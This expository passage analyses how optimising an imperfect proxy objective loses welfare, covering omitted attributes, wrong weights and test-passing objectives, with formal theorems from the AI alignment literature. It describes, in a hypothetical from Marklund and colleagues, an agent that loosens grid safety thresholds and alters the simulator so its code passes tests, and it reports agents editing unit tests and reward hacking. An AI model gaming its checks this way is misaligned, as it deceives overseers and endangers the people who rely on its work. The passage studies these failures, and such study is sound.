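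Anstee's *Proof of Marginal Values* gives the general rule for linear programmes: if a limit moves by Δb, the best value changes by about the shadow price times Δb. UNAM's *marginal values* notes that the rule is reliable only for small enough changes. In Amaldi's problem, the price is 2/3 while the first limit is between 1 and 4. It is 2 below that range and zero above it, where more of the resource is useless. A planner who believes that the limit is 0.5 loses 1.67, whereas applying the price of 2/3 to the whole error would give a loss of only 1.

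Curvature does not remove this first-order loss. Suppose the household has £1,000 to spend and logarithmic utility, but the agent thinks it has £990. Even if the agent divides the £990 perfectly, the budget-equivalent loss is exactly 1%. If the agent instead knows the budget but overrates one of two equally valuable goods by 1% and underrates the other by 1%, the loss is about 0.005%, or one two-hundredth as much. The losses differ because, by the envelope theorem, a wrong weight affects welfare only through the agent's choice, while a tighter limit affects welfare directly.

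An overestimate of the limit leads to a plan the agent can't carry out, and the loss depends on what happens next. If Amaldi's planner assumes a limit of 2.1 and then shrinks the whole plan to fit the true limit of 2, the loss is 0.063, nearly the same as for an underestimate of the same size.

Some limits can be broken. Suppose the household needs to keep £200 for rent, but the agent keeps only £190 and spends the other £10 on goods. If a missing pound of rent does three times as much harm as a missing pound of spending, the household loses roughly £2 of welfare for each pound of error. This loss is also first-order, at a rate equal to the harm per pound from breaking the limit minus the shadow price.

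In the gardener example with λ = μ = 1, an agent that overrates the value of each hour by 0.1 still hires nobody and loses nothing. An agent that values gardening correctly but mistakenly believes that the household must hire at least 0.1 hours loses 0.105. At an interior optimum with the same curvature, a displacement of 0.1 would lose only 0.005. The slope λ is the largest error in marginal value that leaves the optimum at the corner, and it is also the shadow price of the limit. In LINDO Systems' factory example, overrating the profit on a video recorder by up to $3 does no harm, but the factory loses $3 if a mistaken order makes it produce one.

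A limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero. One of the three limits in LINDO Systems' example has 20 units to spare, so a small error in it doesn't reduce profit. Underestimating one of the other two by one unit reduces the $2,100 total profit by $5, and underestimating the other by one unit reduces it by $15. A designer can use shadow prices to decide which limits to measure most carefully.

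When U is strongly concave and the agent knows the constraints, the bound ε²/(2μ) holds at a corner just as it does in the interior, and slack in the first-order condition can reduce the loss to zero. With strongly curved utility, the square law can fail at a corner only if the agent is wrong about the constraints. The bound doesn't cover such errors because it compares two objectives over the same feasible set. Linear utility can also turn a small error into a first-order loss, but this is because it has no curvature.

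## What if the objective leaves something out?

Suppose the household should spend 10% of its budget on medicine, but the agent's objective has no term for medicine. The agent buys none, because a pound spent on medicine adds nothing to V.

A weight of zero is an infinitely large error under the earlier rule for the shopping agent, even though the objective is right about the other nine-tenths of the budget. The rule measures each error by the logarithm of the estimated weight divided by the true one, and this logarithm falls without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

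The bound ε²/(2μ) fails for a related reason. It requires the gradient error at the agent's choice to be at most ε. When the curvature parameter γ is above zero, the marginal value of medicine is cx^(−γ), which grows without limit as the amount x shrinks to zero. Under V, that marginal value is zero for every amount. The agent chooses a basket with no medicine, where the gradient error is infinite, so no finite ε is large enough.

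The error is already large at the best basket, where the last pound spent on medicine adds as much utility as the last pound spent on food, even though medicine takes a small share of the budget. An objective that omits medicine gives the last pound spent on it no value.

A weight that is far too small does less harm than no weight. With logarithmic utility, an agent that gives medicine a tenth of its true weight causes a budget-equivalent loss of 13%. The loss is 44% at a thousandth of the true weight, 72% at a millionth, and total only at zero.

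### The cost of a missing good

We can calculate the loss from omitting a good exactly if the agent weighs all the other goods correctly. Let s be the omitted good's share of the optimal budget. We start with the case where γ is between 0 and 1.

1. The agent divides the whole budget among the remaining goods in the right proportions. Each of them gets 1/(1 − s) times its best amount.
2. In the best basket, each good contributes to total utility in proportion to its share of the budget, so the remaining goods contribute a fraction 1 − s. The larger amounts multiply that contribution by (1 − s)^(γ−1), and the missing good contributes nothing. The agent's basket therefore has (1 − s)^γ times the best utility.
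3. As before, cutting the budget by a fraction b multiplies utility by (1 − b)^(1−γ). Setting the two equal gives

b = 1 − (1 − s)^(γ/(1−γ)).

When γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as the amount of any good approaches zero. A household would be better off with even a millionth of its budget spent optimally than with the whole budget spent on a basket with no medicine, so the budget-equivalent loss is 100%.

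The next table compares an omission with an ordinary error in the weight.

| γ | Medicine (10% share) weighted 20% too low | Medicine omitted | A good with a 1% share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.37% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.23% | 61% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0.21% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 100% | 100% |

As before, higher curvature reduces the household's loss from small errors in the weights, but it increases the loss from omissions. If V has no term for medicine, cutting medicine doesn't lower V, so the agent has no reason to stop before zero. The household's utility is still curved in medicine, and the more curved it is, the more the household loses by going without.

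The 100% figures are extreme because the calculation treats every good as essential, which is plausible for food but not for cinnamon. It also treats the agent as the only source of medicine. Suppose a health service supplies some free medicine, worth 1% of the household's total resources, and the agent cannot sell it. With logarithmic utility, the loss from the agent's omission is then about 13% of those resources instead of 100%. If the free supply is worth only 0.01%, the loss is 45%. So the harm from an omission depends heavily on how far the supply of the omitted good can fall.

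### Attributes nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a more general model around that dependence. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, such as a community's income or safety. True utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. A state is feasible if a cost function C is at most zero there. C also strictly increases with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a lower bound.

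A person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually along a path of feasible states, and the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path.

Their first theorem applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute it mentions. If the state of the world converges, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in the limit.

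1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute is still above its lower bound at the limit.
2. Lowering it slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources, because C rises strictly with that attribute.
3. The robot can spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy mentions, which raises the proxy. The limit was therefore not the proxy's maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be suboptimal. Their second theorem identifies when that state is bad. The condition is that, ignoring the lower bounds, the states that satisfy C and have a utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set for every utility level u. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or very bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute,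 optimisation takes true utility to u or below whenever that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

The logarithmic household is an example if each attribute is the logarithm of the amount of a good. The free supply of medicine sets a lower bound on one attribute. Shrinking that supply from 1% of total resources to 0.01% lowers both the bound and the household's final utility, which falls without limit as the supply approaches zero.

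Diminishing returns help satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource cost. They prove that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. The proof assumes that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that marginal costs stay above some positive minimum. Under those assumptions, each unit of resources the robot moves to a mentioned attribute adds less and less true utility, while each unit it takes from an unmentioned attribute loses at least as much as the one before.

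Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and its proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy covers any other pair of attributes.

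The eventual loss in this example is moderate. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a utility of about 14.1. The system stops reducing the omitted attributes at zero because the cost depends on squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The squared cost also breaks the model's assumption that cost always rises with each attribute.

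### How much the assumptions matter

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's prose restatement, the first theorem's conclusion is close to its premise: if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in other directions, an optimal agent moves as far as it can in that direction.

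The assumption about cost is the one most likely to fail in practice. An unmentioned attribute sometimes helps produce a mentioned one. For example, an agent told only to maximise the number of meals a restaurant serves would not drive the cooks' health to the minimum, because sick cooks serve fewer meals. It would keep them only as healthy as the meals require. An omission does the most harm when the unmentioned attribute competes with the mentioned ones for resources and contributes nothing to them.

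Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why maximising a proxy goes wrong. It is too weak because the second theorem applies only when the lower bounds are low enough. The earlier example of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, but the happiness-maximiser can improve the world because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. In the same example, Neth passes true utility through an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This keeps the ranking of outcomes, so the agent that maximises happiness still ends up in the wrong corner, but compactness no longer holds.

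Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best state, by the first theorem. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started.

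These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but they don't determine the size of the loss. The household satisfies Minimal Balance for every positive γ, because its best basket always includes some medicine, but at γ = 0.1 the loss is only 1.2%. Actual Balance is harder to satisfy at γ = 0.1, because the household's current basket would have to be within 1.2% of the best one. When γ is 1 or more, any current basket with some of every good satisfies Actual Balance.

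### Complete lists with the wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied only proxies that omit attributes, which Neth calls subset proxies. He objects that a proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or measure something people don't value at all, chosen because it usually accompanies something they do value. The first theorem extends to this last kind of proxy, since its proof never assumes that true utility rises with the attributes in the proxy. If people care only about research quality and the agent maximises the number of publications, the agent drives quality to its minimum as long as the two compete for resources, even if they were correlated before the agent started.

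Cross and colleagues use the tradeoff proxies described earlier to study wrong weights. They prove that, when the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded, some tradeoff proxy reliably leads a powerful optimiser to a true utility of η or less if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. The Pareto frontier consists of the points where one attribute can rise only if another falls. In their restaurant example, it includes the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and completely sacrifices customer satisfaction, so some objective that counts both meals and satisfaction leads there.

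The worst feasible state is harder to reach. A tradeoff proxy can target it only if it is on the frontier, which requires that no other feasible state have at least as much of every attribute, or at most as much of every attribute. Cross and colleagues describe such feasible sets as possible but "not terribly natural". A tradeoff proxy still leads to the frontier, whereas the spiked objectives in the same paper can lead to any feasible state.

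This theorem places no limit on the size of the error, so it doesn't contradict the square law. The proof allows V to be any continuous function that rises strictly with every attribute. For a bad point on the frontier, it constructs a V that reaches its maximum over the feasible set only at that point.

With ten equally valuable goods and γ = 0.5, spending everything on one good gives a budget-equivalent loss of 90%, and that basket is on the frontier. But if V belongs to the same family as U, the agent must overrate that good about thirtyfold relative to the others to spend even 99% of the budget on it.

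Cross and colleagues mention a milder case, in which true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. The relative weight of the two attributes is off by a factor of four. If the feasible combinations form a quarter of a disc, the agent loses 20% of the best value. With a proxy of 2.2a + b, which overweights a by 10%, the loss would be 0.07%. Including every attribute is therefore not enough, but a complete list with roughly correct weights does well on a rounded frontier like this one.

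### Holding things still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that several changes to their model prevent the harm. For these results they keep the compactness condition and assume that utility is concave and the feasible set is convex.

The simplest change is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. If the proxy gives the true utility of the mentioned attributes with the others held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Suppose the household already spends 5% of its budget on medicine, half of what it should. If the robot keeps this spending fixed and divides the rest perfectly, the household loses 2% with logarithmic utility, instead of everything.

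Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that holding attributes constant can be undesirable. If the height of a growing tree is not in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The rule therefore suits only a world where the robot causes every change. It also requires the robot to preserve things nobody told it about.

The other approach is to revise the proxy as the world changes. An unconstrained robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from unmentioned attributes only for use on mentioned ones. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, resources move to where they are worth the most, and true utility rises as long as the state stays close to where it began.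 The person then checks the sensitivities again and updates the proxy. This works if the robot changes the world little between updates.

The process can stop short of the best state, because it guarantees improvement only until the most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive. Combining the two approaches removes this problem. At each update, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the state then converges to the best one. In the shopping example, the household would repeatedly tell the agent to move money from the good where the last pound adds least to the good where it adds most.

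The same reviewer objected that computing the sensitivities requires the true utility function, and that a person who had it could give it to the robot. Neth makes a similar objection and adds that people often use proxies because they cannot measure some attributes at all. These objections are strong against the theorem as stated. In practice, a household may be able to tell that it is short of medicine even if it cannot write down its utility for every basket. But it still has to notice the shortage, and people may not be watching an attribute they never thought of.

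Neth considers a weaker rule, under which people stop the agent when true utility starts to fall and then build a better proxy. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even this can be hard to tell, because the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the agent. The agent must also let people switch it off.

### A minimum share for every good

A designer who has a complete list of goods but doubts the weights could make the agent spend a little on everything. Suppose the agent spends 95% of the budget according to its estimates and divides the other 5% equally among all the listed goods. Every good then gets at least 95% of what it would have got if the agent had followed its estimates alone. The household is therefore at least as well off as if it had lost 5% of its budget and the agent had divided the rest according to its estimates.

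The loss is often much smaller than 5%. If it is best to spend 91% of the budget on one good and 1% on each of nine others, an agent with perfect estimates and logarithmic utility loses only 0.8% by following this rule. If it is best to spend equally on all ten goods, the agent loses nothing.

In return, the rule limits the loss when a listed good is wrongly given zero weight. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the agent makes this mistake with one of ten equally valuable goods. Without the rule, the loss is total. With a 5% reserve, the neglected good gets 0.5% of the budget and the loss is about 19%. A 20% reserve would reduce the loss to 8%, though it could increase the loss when the estimates are right. With a hundred equally valuable goods, a 5% reserve limits the loss from the same mistake to 2%.

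The reserve protects less when utility is more curved. With ten equal goods and γ = 2, the same 5% reserve still leaves a loss of 64%, because the omitted good gets only half a per cent of the budget, far too little for something the household badly needs.

Some evidence suggests that AI models give very little weight to values their users care about. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave ten dilemmas to 1,649 adults in the United States and to a range of language models. Each dilemma set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. About 19% of the adults put autonomy first. None of the 23 models in the main comparison did, and the highest weight any of them gave it was 16%. The newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models in the study never chose autonomy in any trial that counted.

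This is weak evidence of a true omission. The weights come from forced choices, so a value that narrowly loses every comparison gets a weight of zero. A model's objective could include autonomy even if the model never chooses it in these ten cases.

The study also shows how much the assumed curvature affects which sets of models count as good. Mitic and colleagues measure each user's welfare by a linear formula and match every user to the most suitable model. The average loss is 0.140 when users can choose from all 23 real models. It falls to 0.074 when they can choose only from two imaginary models, one that gives weight only to honesty and one that gives weight only to autonomy. They acknowledge that this result depends on linearity. Each imaginary model omits four values, so if welfare were logarithmic in the weights, the loss would be total for anyone who cared about even one of the values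 their model omits.

A minimum share does nothing for a good that nobody listed. If medicine is missing from the list, the agent divides the reserve among the other goods and the household gets none. Returning some money to the household can help. If the agent hands back 5% of the budget and the household spends it all on medicine, the loss with logarithmic utility falls from 100% to 2%. This works only if the household recognises what is missing and can buy it.

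### Hedging between objectives

An agent that is uncertain about the right objective might protect the missing good without a special rule. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that diminishing returns lead such an agent to hedge. In his example, a robot doesn't know whether people want it to spend its time on the left or the right, and it gives the left a probability of 50.1%. Without diminishing returns, each turn in the correct place is worth the same amount, so the robot should go left and stay there forever.

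Armstrong then makes the rewards diminish very slowly. After n turns in a place, the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) if that place is the correct one. With any discount on later rewards, the best policy now goes back to both places infinitely often, as long as each has some chance, however small, of being the correct one.

"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. Ignoring travel time and discounting, a robot that is 99% sure of the left first tries the right only after more than 10^42 turns (using natural logarithms). Returns have to diminish much faster than this for hedging to help within any realistic time.

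The logarithmic household does much better. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that medicine deserves 10% of the budget and a 99% chance that it is worthless, with the same total weight on all goods in both cases. The agent maximises expected utility by spending 0.1% of the budget on medicine. If medicine turns out to be worthless, the household loses 0.1%. If medicine does matter, the household loses 31% instead of everything. When γ is 0.1, the agent hardly hedges, but the household then loses only 1.2% by going without medicine.

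Hedging depends on the agent giving the right objective a reasonable probability. Armstrong warns that the agent may not do so, because a learning process that favours simple objectives will penalise the complicated one that people have. Objectives that are easy to satisfy may also attract most of the agent's effort unless someone puts all the objectives on a common scale. If the agent underestimates how quickly returns diminish, it hedges too little.

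In the extreme case, the agent does not consider the right objective. For example, an agent that has never considered medicine buys none, though it would buy a little if it gave medicine a 1% chance of mattering. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* imagines 1,005 variables that people might care about and argues that ordinary expected utility can work if the agent accounts for all its uncertainty and knowledge. This assumes that the important variables are on the list. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies that uncertainty over objectives does not fully solve the problem, and its author withdraws an earlier claim that such uncertainty solves even the simpler part caused by random error in the proxy. Armstrong's later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, accepts that the problem will always remain if the objective misses key variables.

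## Why can an objective pass its tests and still cost a great deal?

A designer who fears a wrong weight or a missing good can test the objective before an agent uses it. The household's designer might draw 1,000 baskets at random, ask the household what each one is worth, and compare the answers with V. If V matches all 1,000 answers, it is probably right about most baskets, but that is not enough for the bounds on the welfare loss to be small. The square law requires a small gradient error at the basket the agent chooses, and the 2δ bound requires a small error at every basket the agent could choose.

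Random draws reveal little about rare mistakes. If V is badly wrong for 0.3% of baskets, a test of 1,000 random draws has about a 5% chance of including none of them. The agent picks the basket with the highest V instead of drawing at random, and a badly overrated basket is more likely than most to be the one it picks.

### One wrong state in four

Cross and colleagues model this gap between testing and optimising. In their simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, U and V give each state a value from 0 to 1, and V passes the test if it differs from U in at most a fraction β of the states. No real test is this strict, because the researchers in the model know the exact share of states where U and V differ, while real tests can only estimate it from a sample.

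In their example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| State | True utility | Agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

This objective is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues call such an objective catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation always leads to the worst state. They prove that if people give no state a perfect value of 1, a test excludes every catastrophic objective only if it allows no errors.

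The more perfect states there are, the more states V must be wrong about to be catastrophic. It must be wrong about every perfect state, because otherwise the agent might settle on one, as well as at least one other state. If half of all states are perfect and U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic V must be wrong about more than half of the states.

Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so 100,000 random checks would miss a single disastrous setting about 91% of the time.

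### A spike that passes any test

In a second model, the world is a point in a cube, with one coordinate for each way it can vary. U and V are continuous, and each has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The test draws states from a fixed distribution, and V passes if the share of draws where it differs from U by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every U, and for any α and β above zero, some V passes this test and still leads a powerful optimiser to the worst state.

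They prove this by building such a V.

1. Start with a copy of U and flatten its extremes. Raise every value below λ to λ and lower every value above 1 − λ to 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. No value moves by more than the tolerance.
2. Take a worst state, b, where U is 0. Within a small radius of b, let V rise in a cone to 1.
3. Choose another state and let V fall in a cone to 0 there, so that V still runs from 0 to 1.
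4. V now differs from U by more than α only inside the two cones. Shrink them until the chance of drawing a state from either one is below β.
5. Only b has a V of 1, so a powerful enough optimiser ends up as close to b as one likes, and U there is close to 0.

Without the flattening, the best state would also have a V of 1 and tie with b. The shrinking works for any test distribution with a probability density, even one that concentrates on states near b. A test that checked b itself could exclude objectives that lead exactly there, but Cross and colleagues note that others would still lead to states almost as bad.

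The theorem also covers strongly concave utilities. It is consistent with the square law, because the gradient error inside the cone is large. With one coordinate, a uniform test and β = 1%, the cones can have a radius of almost 0.0025, and V can rise with a slope of up to about 400.

Cross and colleagues add that their V is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well. Their theorem shows only that a catastrophic objective exists. How likely that objective is depends on how training selects objectives. If training is assumed to favour simple ones, the probability depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language used to measure simplicity. That choice can make the probability of a given objective arbitrarily large or small.

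However, an overrated region can be wide and still pass the test, because with many coordinates a wide cone can contain a tiny share of the test's draws. With ten coordinates, a ball of radius 0.4 fills only 0.027% of the cube. A uniform test that tolerates disagreement in 0.1% of draws would let through cones of that radius, in which V's slope never exceeds 2.5. So a training process that favours smooth objectives would not necessarily avoid this kind of error.

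A limit on the uniform error excludes the worst cases. In this model V is 1 at the agent's choice, so if V is within δ of U everywhere, U is at least 1 − δ at that choice and the loss is at most δ. Such a limit is hard to establish from samples. A designer who knew how fast the error could change from one state to the next could check a grid of states and bound the error in between, but with ten coordinates and a spacing of 0.1, that grid has about 26 billion points.

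### Search finds what the test missed

Whether a rare error does any harm depends on how many options the agent can compare. Suppose V overrates one outcome in 100,000 so badly that it ranks those outcomes above all others. A test of 1,000 random outcomes has about a 1% chance of including one. The table gives the chance that an agent picks an overrated outcome when it takes the highest-V option from random samples of different sizes.

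| Outcomes compared | Chance of a badly overrated choice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

Although V is the same in every row, a designer who watched the weakest agent would see a nearly perfect record, while the strongest agent would fail almost every time.

A capable agent may also interfere with the test. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. They compare this hypothetical example to recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, which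 are small checks on code, to raise their benchmark scores.

### Low average error in reinforcement learning

Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on a set of test cases. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a low average error only guarantees accuracy on cases like those in the set.

A short derivation gives the size of the problem. Let e be the learned reward's average absolute error on the test data. For a given policy (a way of behaving), let C be the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, between how often the policy produces that combination and how often the test data contain it.

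1. The learned reward misjudges the policy's average reward per step by at most Ce, because no case counts more than C times as heavily for the policy as it does in the data.
2. This holds for the agent's policy, with its ratio Ĉ, and for the best policy, with its ratio C∗.
3. The agent prefers its own policy by the learned reward, so its true loss is at most (Ĉ + C∗)e.

Suppose a harmful answer makes up one in 10,000 of a chatbot's test answers. The reward model scores it too high by 1, the full width of the scale, and scores every other answer correctly. The average error is 0.0001. But if the chatbot learns to give this answer every time, its Ĉ is 10,000 and the loss can be as large as 1.

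A low enough average error still guarantees a low loss. If every case makes up at least one in 10,000 of the test data, an average error below 0.0000005 keeps the loss below 1% of the scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that the values two rewards assign to any policy differ by at most a constant times the size of the difference between the rewards, whichever norm measures that size. Average error is a norm if the test data include every case, and in the derivation above the constant grows as the rarest case becomes rarer.

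Training data can also contain misleading patterns that ordinary test data share. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions an image classifier that learned to associate foliage with insects, and so could fail on insects against unusual backgrounds. A test set full of insects on leaves would not expose this error.

### Distances that do limit the loss

STARC, the family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, does not depend on test cases because it compares how two rewards rank policies. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as a bonus for entering a state combined with a matching penalty for leaving it. It then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to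 Misspecification* (2024) describes a version in which a distance of 1 means opposite orders and almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for problems with finitely many states and actions. If someone replaces one policy with another that is at least as good by the proxy, the loss in true reward, as a fraction of its range, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. For every pair of rewards, some replacement of this kind loses at least a smaller constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore proportional to the distance, not to its square.

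This is consistent with the square law because the two results concern different comparisons. On the disc of radius 1, with linear objectives whose directions differ by 10 degrees, an agent that moves from the true optimum to the proxy's optimum loses 0.015, or 0.8% of the range. But the proxy also rates two diametrically opposite points as equal, so an agent that follows it could move from the better one to the worse one and lose 2 sin 10°, or 0.35, which is 17% of the range. The first loss grows with the square of the angle, and the second grows in proportion to it. An agent that reaches the maximum of V on a rounded set faces only the first loss, but one that stops elsewhere, or is used to improve an existing policy, may face the second.

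In the random decision problems described earlier, measuring both size and distance by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised the correlation with the loss from 0.856 to 0.873.

The distance is harder to estimate in a continuous world. Skalse and colleagues also tried Reacher, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a target. They compared the true reward with four others on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 2 (the opposite ranking).

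| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward plus a bonus that cannot affect the ranking | 0.90 |
| Second target added, with less weight | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should have been zero. Skalse and colleagues think the error arises because the estimate adds up absolute values, so all the noise counts as distance. We can use estimates like these to rank candidate objectives, but not to certify that one is close to the truth.

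### The tail of the error

Correlation is another common test of a proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when a high correlation is enough. In its model, each option has a true score G and a measured score M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is usually independent of G. When someone keeps only the options with the highest M, the effect on G depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

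- If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, selection never backfires. The expected G of an option is its M times the squared correlation, so a higher M always means a higher expected G. Within the selected group the correlation between M and G does fall to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution, expected G rises to a plateau. Stricter selection then does no good and no harm.
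- If G is uniform and ξ follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, expected G first rises and then falls sharply. In the end the selected options are no better than random ones.

In the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that selection can be harmful when the fraction selected is smaller than roughly the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of G. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

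The tail of the error distribution determines how the uniform error grows with the number of options. With independent normal errors, the largest error is on average about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 options and about 4.9 among a million, an increase of about 50%. But if the density of the errors falls as the inverse fourth power of their size, the largest error typically grows with the cube root of the number of options, so it is ten times as large among a million options as among a thousand. The 2δ bound is then ten times as loose, although the average error is the same.

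The harm can be unlimited if the tail of the error distribution depends on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G, but huge errors are most common among the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, expected G falls without limit. A designer who checked only the error's mean and variance at each level would not detect the problem.

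They also simulate a recommender system that shifts its user's tastes. The designer knows what the user really likes but greatly underestimates how suggestible the user is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured satisfaction correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of only 986, more than 98% below the best version's 56,539. True satisfaction in this simulation has an extremely narrow peak, since missing the user's current taste by 0.003 halves it. The result therefore shows how large the loss can be despite a high correlation, but not how common such losses are.

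### How much must a safe objective contain?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences an objective needs before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They measure this in bits, as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. If the proxy can be built from a fixed-length message, such as a set of human judgements, that message must contain at least that many bits.

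Their main theorem gives a lower limit. Let s be the average true reward that counts as safe. Let v be the average true reward from perfectly maximising the best objective chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the probability that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest such probability. If maximising the proxy is safe, then

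information ≥ (1/p) · KL(s‖v),

where KL(s‖v) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and v. If s is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is prohibitively large. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan covering enough contingencies might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence term depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. With s at 0.5, it reaches a terabyte only if v is about 2^(−16 trillion).

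The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Smooth utility is the opposite case: in the thermostat example, the best temperature and the curvature determine the household's utility at every temperature. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent.

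In the second version, p refers to whole groups of outcomes. Suppose one group contained every outcome in which the grid runs as usual, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. Then p would be close to 1, and with the same s and v the limit would fall to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, so a group is no easier to reach than any one detailed history within it. This assumption is hard to accept for a grid, because an operator can reliably keep the power on without being able to choose the exact sequence of demands and sensor readings.

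### What experiments have found

Karwowski and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on the Goodhart effect, and their figure of 19.3% comes from 30,400 data points. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random decision problems with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped problems. In each run, they used ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward and optimised each one with increasing pressure. Short-sighted agents were less affected.

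Earlier work used larger systems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on scores from a "gold standard" reward, which stood in for true utility, and then optimised a language model against them. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score followed a Goodhart curve, and the effect was weaker for larger reward models and for those with more training data. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2021), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxies by hand for several environments. Most of these led to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in a way the designer did not intend.

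None of these experiments tests the square law directly. A direct test would keep a curved true utility fixed, change the size of the error in V and measure how the loss grows. Karwowski and colleagues used rewards that are linear in the agent's behaviour, so they have no curvature. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the reward model, which affect the error only indirectly. The Goodhart curve describes what happens as optimisation increases, not as the error grows.

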